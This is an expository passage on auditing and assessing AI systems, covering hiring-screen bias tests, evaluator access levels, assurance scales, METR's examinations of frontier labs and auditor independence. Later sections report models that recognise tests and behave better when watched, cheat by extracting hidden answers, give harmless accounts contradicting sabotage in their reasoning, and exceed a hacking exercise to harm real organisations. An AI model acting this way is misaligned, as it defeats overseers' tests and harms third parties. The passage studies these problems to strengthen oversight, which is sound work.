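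In the prioritisation stage, Hasan and colleagues group the harms by the feature of the product that mainly causes them, and consider how essential that feature is. The questionnaire's time limit may contribute nothing to the choice of warehouse workers, in which case the employer can drop it at no cost. They then estimate how likely each harm is and how bad it would be, and multiply the two to get an expected risk. They do the same for the closest alternative that uses no AI. Here that would be recruiters reading every CV. With invented scores from 1 to 5, the result might look like this:

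| Possible harm | With the screen (likelihood × magnitude) | Recruiters reading every CV |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled applicants cannot finish the application | 4 × 5 = 20 | 1 × 5 = 5 |
| Recruiters never read the applications of suitable people | 4 × 3 = 12 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| The judgement of applicants is a poor guide to job performance | 3 × 4 = 12 | 3 × 4 = 12 |

The two harms both score 12, but comparing them with the alternative changes what the employer should do first. Poor judgement of applicants is just as much of a problem when people read the CVs, so abandoning the screen would not cure it. The unread applications, however, are mostly a result of the ranking.

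An average can hide who is harmed, though. Hasan and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars that hit fewer pedestrians than human drivers do, but disproportionately hit people of colour. They would still count that harm as significant. The same would be true of a hiring screen that made fewer mistakes than recruiters but made most of them about one group.

The scores are also judgements, and another assessor might give a 2 where this one gave a 4. Multiplying them gives a near-certain nuisance (5 × 1) the same score as a rare disaster (1 × 5), though few people would consider the two morally equivalent. The ranking is a sensible way to decide what to examine first when time is limited, but it does not measure harm the way the impact ratio measures selection.

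Hasan and colleagues choose the tests for bias only after this, because the list of harms shows what is worth testing. One option is to compare error rates among people who could do the job. Suppose that experienced supervisors read all 1,800 applications without seeing the scores, and judge 400 of the men and 400 of the women suitable. The screen selected 240 of these men and 160 of these women, so it rejected 40% of the suitable men and 60% of the suitable women. The impact ratio of 0.83 did not reveal so large a gap, because a larger share of the women were suitable. However, if the supervisors have the same biases as the screen, the test will understate the bias.

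The assessor could also feed the software pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent sex or race, or look for details such as schools and hobbies that the model may be using as substitutes for sex or race. Hasan and colleagues would ideally use a large set of real CVs from people who have stated their own race and gender. Small companies often lack such data, so the assessor may have to write artificial CVs to test for the failures that seem most likely.

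Before testing starts, the assessor freezes the data set. Hasan and colleagues recommend that one person choose the data and another run the tests. Their own team was too small for this, so they adopted a formal policy of approving the data set beforehand and changing it only after discussing it again and documenting that discussion. Freezing the data matters most when a demographic group is small. If someone removed 25 of the rejected Black women from the example because their applications seemed incomplete, the selection rate for Black women would rise from 18% to 24%, which is exactly four-fifths of the men's 30%.

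The recruiter's remark about the first hundred names leads to another test. Suppose that 72 of those names belong to men and 28 to women. If "selected" means that a recruiter reads the application, the rates are 7.2% for men and 3.5% for women, and the impact ratio falls from 0.83 to 0.49. The auditor's arithmetic was correct, but the cut-off it measured made little difference to who got the job. An auditor who followed the EEOC answers closely might have caught this, because that means testing the whole selection process, up to the final decision, before its individual steps. An auditor hired to examine only the software would have had no reason to test the whole process.

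According to the EEOC text, evidence that is good enough to justify screening people out may not be good enough to justify ranking those who remain. The screen might reliably identify people who cannot do the job and still be unable to tell the 20th-best applicant from the 200th. The assessor could check this by comparing hired applicants' scores with their later performance. But the employer has no performance records for the people it rejected, so the comparison covers only a narrow and mostly high-scoring group. Hiring a few low-scoring applicants would give better evidence, but most employers would not agree to it.

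It is hard to judge how well this method works in practice. Hasan and colleagues are bound by confidentiality agreements, so their published examples do not come from actual clients, although the lessons do. They report no figures on whether clients followed their advice or whether harm fell as a result, so the case for the method rests mainly on their experience as consultants who sell it. The method is still plausible, and its order of work makes more sense than testing for bias first and considering its effects later.

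### Examining how the system was built

Both examinations so far have concentrated on what the screen does and how people use it. The framework in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* also covers the decisions that led to the system, on the view that a poor process tends to produce a poor result. Its authors, at Carnegie Mellon University, give the examiner four tools:

- A responsibility matrix for working out who was involved at each stage, from the original idea to monitoring after release. It covers leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and the communities affected.
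- A set of interview questions for each of these roles.
- A "maturity matrix" for grading the organisation on each topic, from "Lagging" through "Basic" and "Intermediate" to "Industry-Leading". Every topic gets one grade for process and another for outcome.
- A template for the final report, which includes recommendations.

One topic is how well a system fits the way people already work. If the hiring screen's developers never studied how recruiters already choose applicants, their process would be graded "Lagging". If they did study it, but the recruiters' existing method turned out to be better than the screen in every relevant respect, the process could get a high grade while the outcome would be graded "Lagging". Separate grades are useful because the care a team takes doesn't always match the quality of the screen it builds.

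The examiner also collects data, code, models and documents, then gives the whole system one of four grades: complies with best practice, meets only baseline expectations, falls short of the baseline, or could not be judged because the examiner did not get enough access. The last grade is sensible because without it a company might do better by withholding evidence than by handing over something damaging. The researchers set the baseline themselves from earlier literature and their own experience, so meeting it is not the same as meeting an accepted standard.

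The researchers tried the framework on two real systems. One was a tool for labelling business documents at a large private firm, which had already abandoned it. They interviewed four of the employees involved. The other was a tool to help a public agency allocate housing assistance, which was still in testing. They interviewed seven people about it, including three end-users. They also gave six practitioners a ten-minute presentation of the framework and asked for their opinions.

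At the private firm, the researchers learned that business leaders had pushed for the tool to show that they were doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it was feasible. The project team had not adequately consulted the intended users. One designer described "building something that no one was asking for", and the users received it poorly. At the public agency, one end-user wanted concrete information about the tool's effects on people seeking housing, but had no way to get it. Three successive teams had worked on that tool, losing knowledge along the way. The researchers concluded that an examination is most valuable early, when problems are easier to fix and the people who made the decisions are still there to explain them.

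An impact ratio would not have revealed any of this. But *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* gives only weak evidence that the framework was what brought the complaints to light, since an attentive manager who interviewed the same people might have heard them too. The researchers had no comparison group, and they describe the trials as exploratory. They also used the first trial to help write the maturity matrix, so that trial did not test the matrix independently. More seriously, they collected no data, performance records or documentation from either system, which left the outcome half of the framework largely untested. Part of their funding came from the accounting firm PwC, which sells assurance services.

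The researchers also interviewed nobody from the affected communities in either trial, and an end-user at the housing agency doubted that people in need of housing would understand the questions. One of the practitioners, a lawyer at a car company, could not imagine any organisation they had worked with volunteering for such an examination. Others thought that versions for particular industries might attract more interest. A hiring version would probably also help by giving some topics more weight than others. The general framework weights them all equally, although an application form that blind people cannot use is clearly worse than incomplete paperwork.

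### How one examination can improve the other

An assessor may find more than an auditor but achieve less. If the assessor tells the employer that women's impact ratio is 0.49 among the applications that recruiters read, the employer can file the report and change nothing, because no rule makes that ratio a failing result. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that without a serious commitment from the client, the assessment "may come to nothing". An assessor also depends on the people who agree to talk. If the recruiter had said that she read every application, perhaps because her manager was in the room, the assessor might never have run the test.

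Hasan and colleagues expect audits and assessments to help each other. In the example, whoever writes the criteria for the next audit could use the assessment's findings to require the auditor to compare groups by sex and race together, to report how many people abandoned the questionnaire, and to count as selected only those whose applications a recruiter reads. Once an auditor has verified the records and established that the screen selects women less often, a later assessor can spend the time finding out why.

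Assessors also help clients prepare for audits, which is more useful if the client fixes the system than if it only learns how to pass. The employer in the example could lower the cut-off until the screen selected 900 of the 1,000 men and 700 of the 800 women. The impact ratio would rise to 0.97 and the difference in selection rates would no longer be statistically significant, so the screen would pass both of the auditor's tests comparing men and women. But recruiters would still read only the first hundred applications, 72 of them from men. An auditor could catch this only if the criteria required counting the applications that recruiters read.

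## What the examiner may see, and how sure the conclusion can be

A recruiter told the assessor of the hiring screen that recruiters rarely read past the first hundred names. An examiner who could only send test applications to the software would not have found this out. An examiner's access limits what they can conclude, and for most AI systems the company under examination decides how much access to give.

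*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) compares what auditors can do with different kinds of access. It takes the terms "black-box" and "white-box" from software testing and adds "outside-the-box" for information about how a company built a system and uses it. As far as was publicly known in early 2024, outside examiners of the leading AI models had mostly been limited to sending queries and reading short descriptions of the models.

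### Queries

An examiner with black-box access chooses inputs, sends them to the system and studies the outputs. Such queries work well for measuring how often something happens in a defined set of inputs, such as the error rates that Buolamwini and Gebru measured on their set of portraits of politicians. Queries can also prove that a failure is possible, since one harmful answer is enough.

Queries are much worse at showing that a failure will not happen. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous instructions in response to one request in 10,000, and an examiner sends it 1,000 typical requests. The chance of seeing even one failure is 1 − 0.9999^1,000, or about 9.5%. An examiner who sends 3,000 requests and sees no failure can be 95% confident that the rate is below about one in a thousand. But at a rate just under that, a service that answers ten million requests a day would still fail nearly ten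 thousand times daily. Malicious users also do not choose their requests at random. Casper and colleagues point out that nobody can test every possible input, so examiners have to guess which ones matter. They tend to miss jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around safeguards, and backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave.

An examiner who can only query a system also cannot test its parts separately. A filter may be blocking the model's worst answers, and the examiner cannot distinguish this from a model that would never give them. The difference matters if someone steals the model or the company loosens the filter. A developer who knows the tests in advance can also train the system to pass them without fixing the underlying fault.

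### The inside of the model

White-box access lets the examiner inspect the model's parameters, its activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) and its gradients, which show how a small change would alter the output. The examiner can also fine-tune the model (train it further).

Gradients help the examiner find the inputs most likely to cause a failure with less guessing. Fine-tuning can reveal whether a model that refuses to help with a cyberattack lacks the skill or has only learned to refuse. Examiners can also use interpretability tools to look for patterns in the activations that correspond to concepts. In the hiring screen, these tools might show that the score depends on a pattern that tracks applicants' sex, even though no field in the application records it.

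White-box access therefore supports stronger claims about what a model could do at worst, and sometimes about why it behaves as it does. It still doesn't prove that a failure is impossible, since an unsuccessful attack may just have been a poor one. A model's parameters also contain no record of who approved its release or whether anyone ignored a warning.

One intermediate arrangement is grey-box access, which gives an examiner some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. Casper and colleagues describe another, "de facto white-box" access, in which examiners can run any process on the model but cannot copy its parameters. This restriction addresses the most obvious security objection. Brundage and colleagues report that OpenMined tested technology for such mutually protected examinations with the AI company Anthropic and the UK AI Security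 Institute (UK AISI), a government body, but only on small systems outside normal use.

Companies have argued that examiners do not need access to a system's internals. In 2021 Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Google was partly right, because the code that trains a model reveals little about how the model will behave. But that is a reason to give examiners the trained model as well as the code, and it doesn't justify limiting them to queries.

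### Documents, data and people

Outside-the-box access covers training data, code, records of internal tests and details of how people use the system. Brundage and colleagues would add incident reports, meeting notes, records of computing power and interviews with staff. Examiners can use this material to check claims about a company's conduct, such as whether it completed a safety test before release and whether anyone acted on the result. It also improves the other kinds of testing, since an examiner who has read about a recent incident knows which queries to try.

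The weakness of relying on documents and interviews is that the company wrote most of the documents and may choose which employees the examiner meets. The documents also show only what the company believed about the model, so the examiner still needs to test the model.

Even with good access to one system, an examiner can draw the wrong conclusion about a company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. A company might tightly control its public chatbot while its own engineers use a more capable version with broader permissions. Or it might protect the chatbot well but store the model's parameters so carelessly that a thief could steal them and run the model without safeguards. In both cases a favourable report on the chatbot would be accurate but would mislead readers who took it as a report on the company.

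### What access costs the examiner

Anyone can query a public service, but deeper access normally needs the company's consent. UK AISI has more standing than most outsiders. According to UK AISI, the British government established it in 2023 and it studied more than 30 of the most capable systems in about two years. Yet Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without submitting it to the institute, the first time it had done so. Such testing has largely been voluntary, so the institute's access depends on the companies' goodwill.

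An examiner who wants to be invited back has a reason not to annoy the company. Even without changing a finding, the examiner might choose a less awkward question or give up more easily when the company doesn't send a document. But an examiner who refuses the company's terms can see only what any customer can see.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence among the qualities its outside evaluators need, and gives holding shares in the company as an example of what would compromise their independence. The requirements are sensible, but the company being evaluated sets them and picks the evaluators.

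Brundage and colleagues propose giving examiners some leverage through a rule borrowed from financial auditing. If a company refused access without adequate justification, the auditor would draw an adverse inference, and the company could take the dispute to arbitration. This could work well if investors or regulators cared about the auditor's verdict, but it would do little for a volunteer tester whose contract lets the company block publication.

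### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants have long had to tell readers how much work supports a conclusion. When they examine subjects other than past financial statements, many follow ISAE 3000, an international standard that distinguishes reasonable from limited assurance. Reasonable assurance requires the practitioner to gather enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level. Limited assurance allows less work and a higher risk, but must still give readers a meaningful degree of confidence. The standard does not attach a percentage to either level.

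The wording of the conclusion also differs between reasonable and limited assurance. Suppose the employer with the hiring screen states that women's impact ratio last year was 0.83. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner might recalculate the ratio from the original records, trace a sample of applicants through the software's logs and test whether anyone could have altered the data. The practitioner would then give a positive conclusion that, in their opinion, the employer has stated the ratio correctly in all material respects. For limited assurance, the practitioner might ask how staff calculated the figure and check that it agrees with the monthly totals. The conclusion would then be worded negatively, stating that nothing has come to the practitioner's attention to suggest that the figure is materially wrong. If something looks wrong, the practitioner has to investigate further before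 concluding.

Even reasonable assurance is not certainty, because practitioners work from samples and a determined fraudster can deceive them. Either level of assurance can accompany a favorable or an unfavorable conclusion, so a practitioner could have reasonable assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible.

AI testers often write conclusions in the negative form without using the accountants' terms. They may write "We found no evidence that the model can help with a cyberattack" after three days of queries or after three months of work inside the company. A reader who takes this to mean that the model cannot help with a cyberattack is drawing a much stronger conclusion than the testers did.

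### Four levels for AI audits

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale of AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, for audits of companies that build the most capable models. Auditors take less on trust at each higher level.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a system, some documents and interviews | Most of what the company tells the auditor |
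| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; grey-box access, extensive documents, interviews across departments | That the areas sampled are typical, and that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to every model and authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; checks on hardware, unannounced inspections, several separate teams | That nobody has a wholly new way to evade the checks or has broken well-studied cryptography |

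An AAL-1 auditor can find glaring gaps and dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests. An AAL-2 auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and can catch carelessness or selective reporting of favorable results. Detecting deliberate fraud mostly requires AAL-3 or above. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year.

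They judged AAL-1 to be the highest level anyone had reached by the end of 2025, and thought AAL-2 would be possible by early to mid-2026. One of the first examinations they placed at AAL-1 was METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Some of them worked at METR, but they put its work at the lowest level, so the rating does little to promote it.

Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 looked very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. At AAL-3, auditors would need a reliable account of all the company's computing power, so that it could not train a model in secret, and the researchers acknowledge that this is technically hard. Auditors would also need an oversight body to read their unredacted reports and someone other than the auditee to pay them. AAL-4 adds hardware that can prove what it has computed, and auditors who destroy sample chips to look for tampering.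 It is meant for cases where even a hostile government must believe the result, such as a treaty between the United States and China. Brundage and colleagues guessed that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if major investment began soon.

The scale is useful because it makes auditors state their assumptions, but the AALs rise with both the strength of the evidence and the share of the company that the auditor covers. ISAE 3000 keeps these separate, so an accountant can give reasonable assurance about a single figure. A short AAL-1 audit could establish beyond much doubt that a model writes working attack code, because one working example would be enough, but it would provide almost no evidence about the rest of the company. The name "limited assurance" is also a little confusing, since Brundage and colleagues accept that AAL-1 work would not qualify as an audit under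 some standards in other fields.

### METR's examinations of OpenAI and Anthropic

In June 2026, METR published an examination of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). OpenAI let METR query the finished model and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. METR could also read the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire and told METR about some internal incidents. This is close to the access that Brundage and colleagues describe for AAL-1.

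METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating.

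| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Outside the test's reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on test scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. The conclusion may well have been correct, but METR's own measurement did little to support it.

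METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve the text. By METR's account, they had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the work as "robust formal oversight". An earlier METR report, on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, included the same notice about confidentiality and approval.

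Anthropic gave METR much deeper access a few months later. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) asked how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team spent eleven weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October, and did the work of roughly 2.5 full-time employees. It held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. METR took no payment, though it used free access to Anthropic's models for the analysis.

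METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The estimate was uncertain partly because it depended on choices in the analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that different ways of analysing the test scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that adding other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

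The contract let Anthropic remove any non-public information from the published text, but METR could disclose the removals and whether a finding depended on the missing material. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the details could help other AI developers move faster. That reason is plausible, but it is also convenient for a company with competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers that METR had a stronger case than it could publish. That may be true, but readers cannot check it, even though outside examination was supposed to solve that problem.

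Still, METR could disagree with Anthropic in public, which is better evidence of independence than a clause in a contract. A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said it was plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

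A smaller METR review from the same autumn had nearly the opposite terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Under this weaker contract, Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, probably because the examiners had seen fewer commercial secrets. An examiner with more access will see more that the company wants to keep private, so more access does not automatically give readers more evidence.

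### Are these audits?

METR's two studies meet some, but not all, of the five tests that separate an audit from an assessment. METR published its work for outsiders, which counts towards an audit. In the GPT-5.6 Sol examination, it gave something close to a yes-or-no answer against a written threshold, but OpenAI wrote the threshold and could block much of the report. In the acceleration study, METR had stronger publication rights and far better evidence, but the main result was an estimate, with no pass mark. METR's preferred word, "assessment", seems right for both.

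On the AAL scale, the acceleration study comes closest to AAL-2. It lasted for months and drew on interviews and extensive internal data, but it was narrower than a full AAL-2 audit because it examined one question rather than the company's safety practices as a whole.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that anyone can yet audit companies for the risk that people lose control of AI. Companies do not make standardised claims about this risk that an examiner could verify, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Cotra works at METR, but the essay gives her personal views. Her objection is convincing for broad claims that a model is safe but weaker for narrower ones, since an auditor can already check whether a company ran the tests it promised to run before a release.

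Deeper access is becoming more common. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

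### When a finding expires

An examination describes a system at one time. If the supplier of the hiring screen retrains its model in March, last year's impact ratio describes the old model. Brundage and colleagues note that changes to a chatbot's standing instructions, filters, memory or available tools may also alter its behaviour, even if the model itself stays the same. They warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

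METR published its review of Anthropic's mid-July models on 5 November, almost four months later, and within a week Anthropic had released newer ones. The review still has some value because it also covers how Anthropic reasons about risk, which probably changes more slowly than its models. But a customer deciding in November whether to use the newest model could not rely on the review alone.

Brundage and colleagues propose timing checks according to how fast the thing being checked changes. Auditors would examine a company's governance once or twice a year, review each major release or serious incident, and monitor the system's everyday behaviour automatically. They would state which version and settings each conclusion covered, and the conclusion would lapse when those changed materially. Someone must then decide which changes are material. A company that updates its service every week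 has an obvious reason to call most updates minor, but auditors would never finish if they had to reopen the audit after every update.

The auditor also needs to know that customers are using the model that was tested. At AAL-2, auditors would compare statistical signatures of the outputs to confirm this. Without such a check, a company could submit a cautious version for testing and sell a more permissive one.

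### Models that recognise tests

A test is useful only if the system behaves roughly the same way when nobody is testing it. Software that can't detect a test usually does, but recent AI models can often tell when they are being tested. UK AISI found that all the models in one of its studies could reliably distinguish its test scenarios from real use when asked.

A model that can recognise tests may have a much lower failure rate in an examination than in use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the runs it takes to be tests and in 10% of other runs. If it recognises 90% of an examiner's tests, the examiner will measure a failure rate of 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%. If it mistakes only 10% of real work for a test, its failure rate in use will be 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 10% = 9.1%. More tests of the same kind would make the examiner more confident in the wrong number. If the model recognised every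 test, the examiner would learn nothing about the 10% rate.

However, a model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave differently. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI compared how six models responded to things like warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect from models that behave well only when watched. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and the correct and incorrect explanations moved its success rate in opposite directions.

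*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a forum post by peralice, reports a more worrying result from an informal experiment. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task that tempted it to do so, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark that "measures agent behaviour". The same sentence lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the work, which used a single artificial task, very tentative. The result may also fit OpenAI's better than it first appears to, because the added sentence hints at the test's purpose as well as revealing that the task is a test.

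Examiners with white-box access can look inside the model for signs that it recognizes a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema discusses Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. Investigators used interpretability tools on transcripts of test sessions and found that in 43% of the transcripts, an internal sense of being tested was connected to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 5. But cheema objects that Anthropic did not report how much these choices differed from what the model would otherwise have done, or whether they were better or worse. Without that information, a reader knows that the test results need correcting, but not by how much.

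A model can also mistake the real world for a test. In July 2026 UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with the usual cybersecurity safeguards switched off and a real internet connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in a simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that examiners count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to believe that nothing is real. This is good advice,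 because otherwise a company could dismiss any failure as play-acting and leave it unfixed.

Good behaviour is harder to interpret, and examiners who see only behaviour have few ways to find out why a model behaved as it did. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that models' ability to recognise tests increasingly undermines black-box testing for deception and similar behaviour. Apollo would benefit from the access it asks for, but its argument can be judged on its merits. Reading a model's chain of thought also helps, because it can contradict the model's account of its work. UK AISI studied cases in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview continued sabotage that it had begun earlier. In 65% of them, the model's reasoning did not match the harmless account it gave of its work, compared with 5% to 8% for two older models.

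Chain of thought may not remain so informative. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on the institute's pre-release tests of models to examine monitorability, the extent to which someone watching a model's actions and reasoning can catch it doing something undesirable. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. Hsu and Arnesen's comparison of tests with real use offers another check, one that does not rely on a model's stated reasoning. But it requires records of what customers' systems did, which an outside examiner can get only from the company.

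## Independence, and who pays the auditor

A company that decides what an examiner may see usually also chooses the examiner, pays the fee and decides whether to hire them again. Independence is freedom from financial, personal or contractual ties that could influence the examiner's conclusion. An examiner can have no financial tie to a company but still have a personal one, so readers learn little from the word "independent" on a report unless the examiner explains which ties are absent.

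### The parts of independence

The fee is the most obvious tie between an auditor and the company it audits. Brundage and colleagues argue that payment should never depend on the audit's result, and that audit firms should avoid relying on any one client for a large share of their revenue. In other fields the limit is typically 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. A firm that audited only developers of the most capable AI models would need at least seven clients of equal size to keep each below 15%, and there may not be enough such developers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit.

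Fees for other services can threaten an auditor's independence more than the audit fee does. If an accounting firm earns $300,000 from auditing a company's hiring software and $5 million from advising it on tax, a harsh audit puts the $5 million at risk as well.

People who move between companies and audit firms bring friendships and loyalties with them, and an auditor who hopes to work for the auditee next year has a reason to be lenient now. The usual remedy is a cooling-off period. Because so few people understand frontier models, Brundage and colleagues would let a company's recent employees work on its audit as subcontractors with a narrow technical task, but not lead the audit. They admit that the official leader might lead in name only while a subcontractor does the real work. They would also have lead auditors sign their findings, a practice that has improved results in financial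 auditing.

Auditors who own shares in the company they audit benefit directly from good news about it. Brundage and colleagues say that lead auditors should hold none, and that everyone else on the team should disclose theirs. But former employees of a private company may be unable to sell their shares at short notice, and anyone with an index fund may indirectly own a small part of a developer.

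An examiner who takes no money from a company can still depend on it for access to its next model. A company that can narrow the examiner's questions or delete the answers can also shape the report without influencing the examiner. OpenAI had this kind of power over METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, so METR warned readers about it.

### When the auditee chooses and pays

Suppose an audit firm makes a profit of $200,000 a year from a client that it expects to keep for five more years, and it finds that the client's system fails. If reporting this makes the client 50 percentage points more likely to leave at once, an honest report has an expected cost of 0.5 × 5 × $200,000 = $500,000. If a false report has a 2% chance of being exposed, it is the more profitable choice unless exposure would cost the firm more than $25 million, but at a 20% chance that threshold falls to $2.5 million.

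The company can also shop for a lenient auditor. It may not need a dishonest one, because honest auditors differ in their judgement, especially when the criteria are vague. If each of five auditors independently has a 30% chance of passing a borderline system, the chance that at least one would pass it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. A company that can find out how all five are likely to judge its system before signing a contract will probably find one that would pass it.

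Credit ratings show signs of the same incentive. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by borrowers plausibly had more business at stake. But a difference between two ratings doesn't show which one is right. For their own study, Duflo and colleagues chose a market in which they could measure the truth.

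### The experiment in Gujarat

In 1996 a court in the Indian state of Gujarat introduced yearly environmental audits for factories with high pollution potential. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that would cost around 40,000 rupees to do properly at a typical textile factory, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

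Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that qualified for audits by private firms. Most were textile factories. A random draw put 233 of them under the new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
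- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, which covered the average cost of the work and left a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges remeasured a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew that this could happen but not when, and the typical check came ten days after the audit visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

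Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made surprise visits to a sample of plants under the old system, so the researchers could check auditors in both groups against the same standard.

Auditors' reports under the old system were largely false. Auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the engineers found 59% above it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the engineers' readings. If the plants had really been keeping their emissions just under the limit, the engineers would have found the same cluster.

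Across all pollutants, the estimates for the two groups were approximately as follows:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to the engineers | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

The new system therefore removed about four-fifths of the false reports, and not only by attracting better auditors. Duflo and colleagues compared how fifteen firms behaved when they worked under both systems in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system.

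Pollution was also lower at plants under the new system, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old one, about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference, and capping the highest 1% of readings shrinks it to about 0.11. Duflo and colleagues think those readings were genuine, because the plants had a history of violations.

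The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. This fits the way the regulator punished plants. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off utilities over 70% of the time. It did so less than 10% of the time for plants less than 50% over the limit. Those plants had little reason to clean up even when the auditor told the truth.

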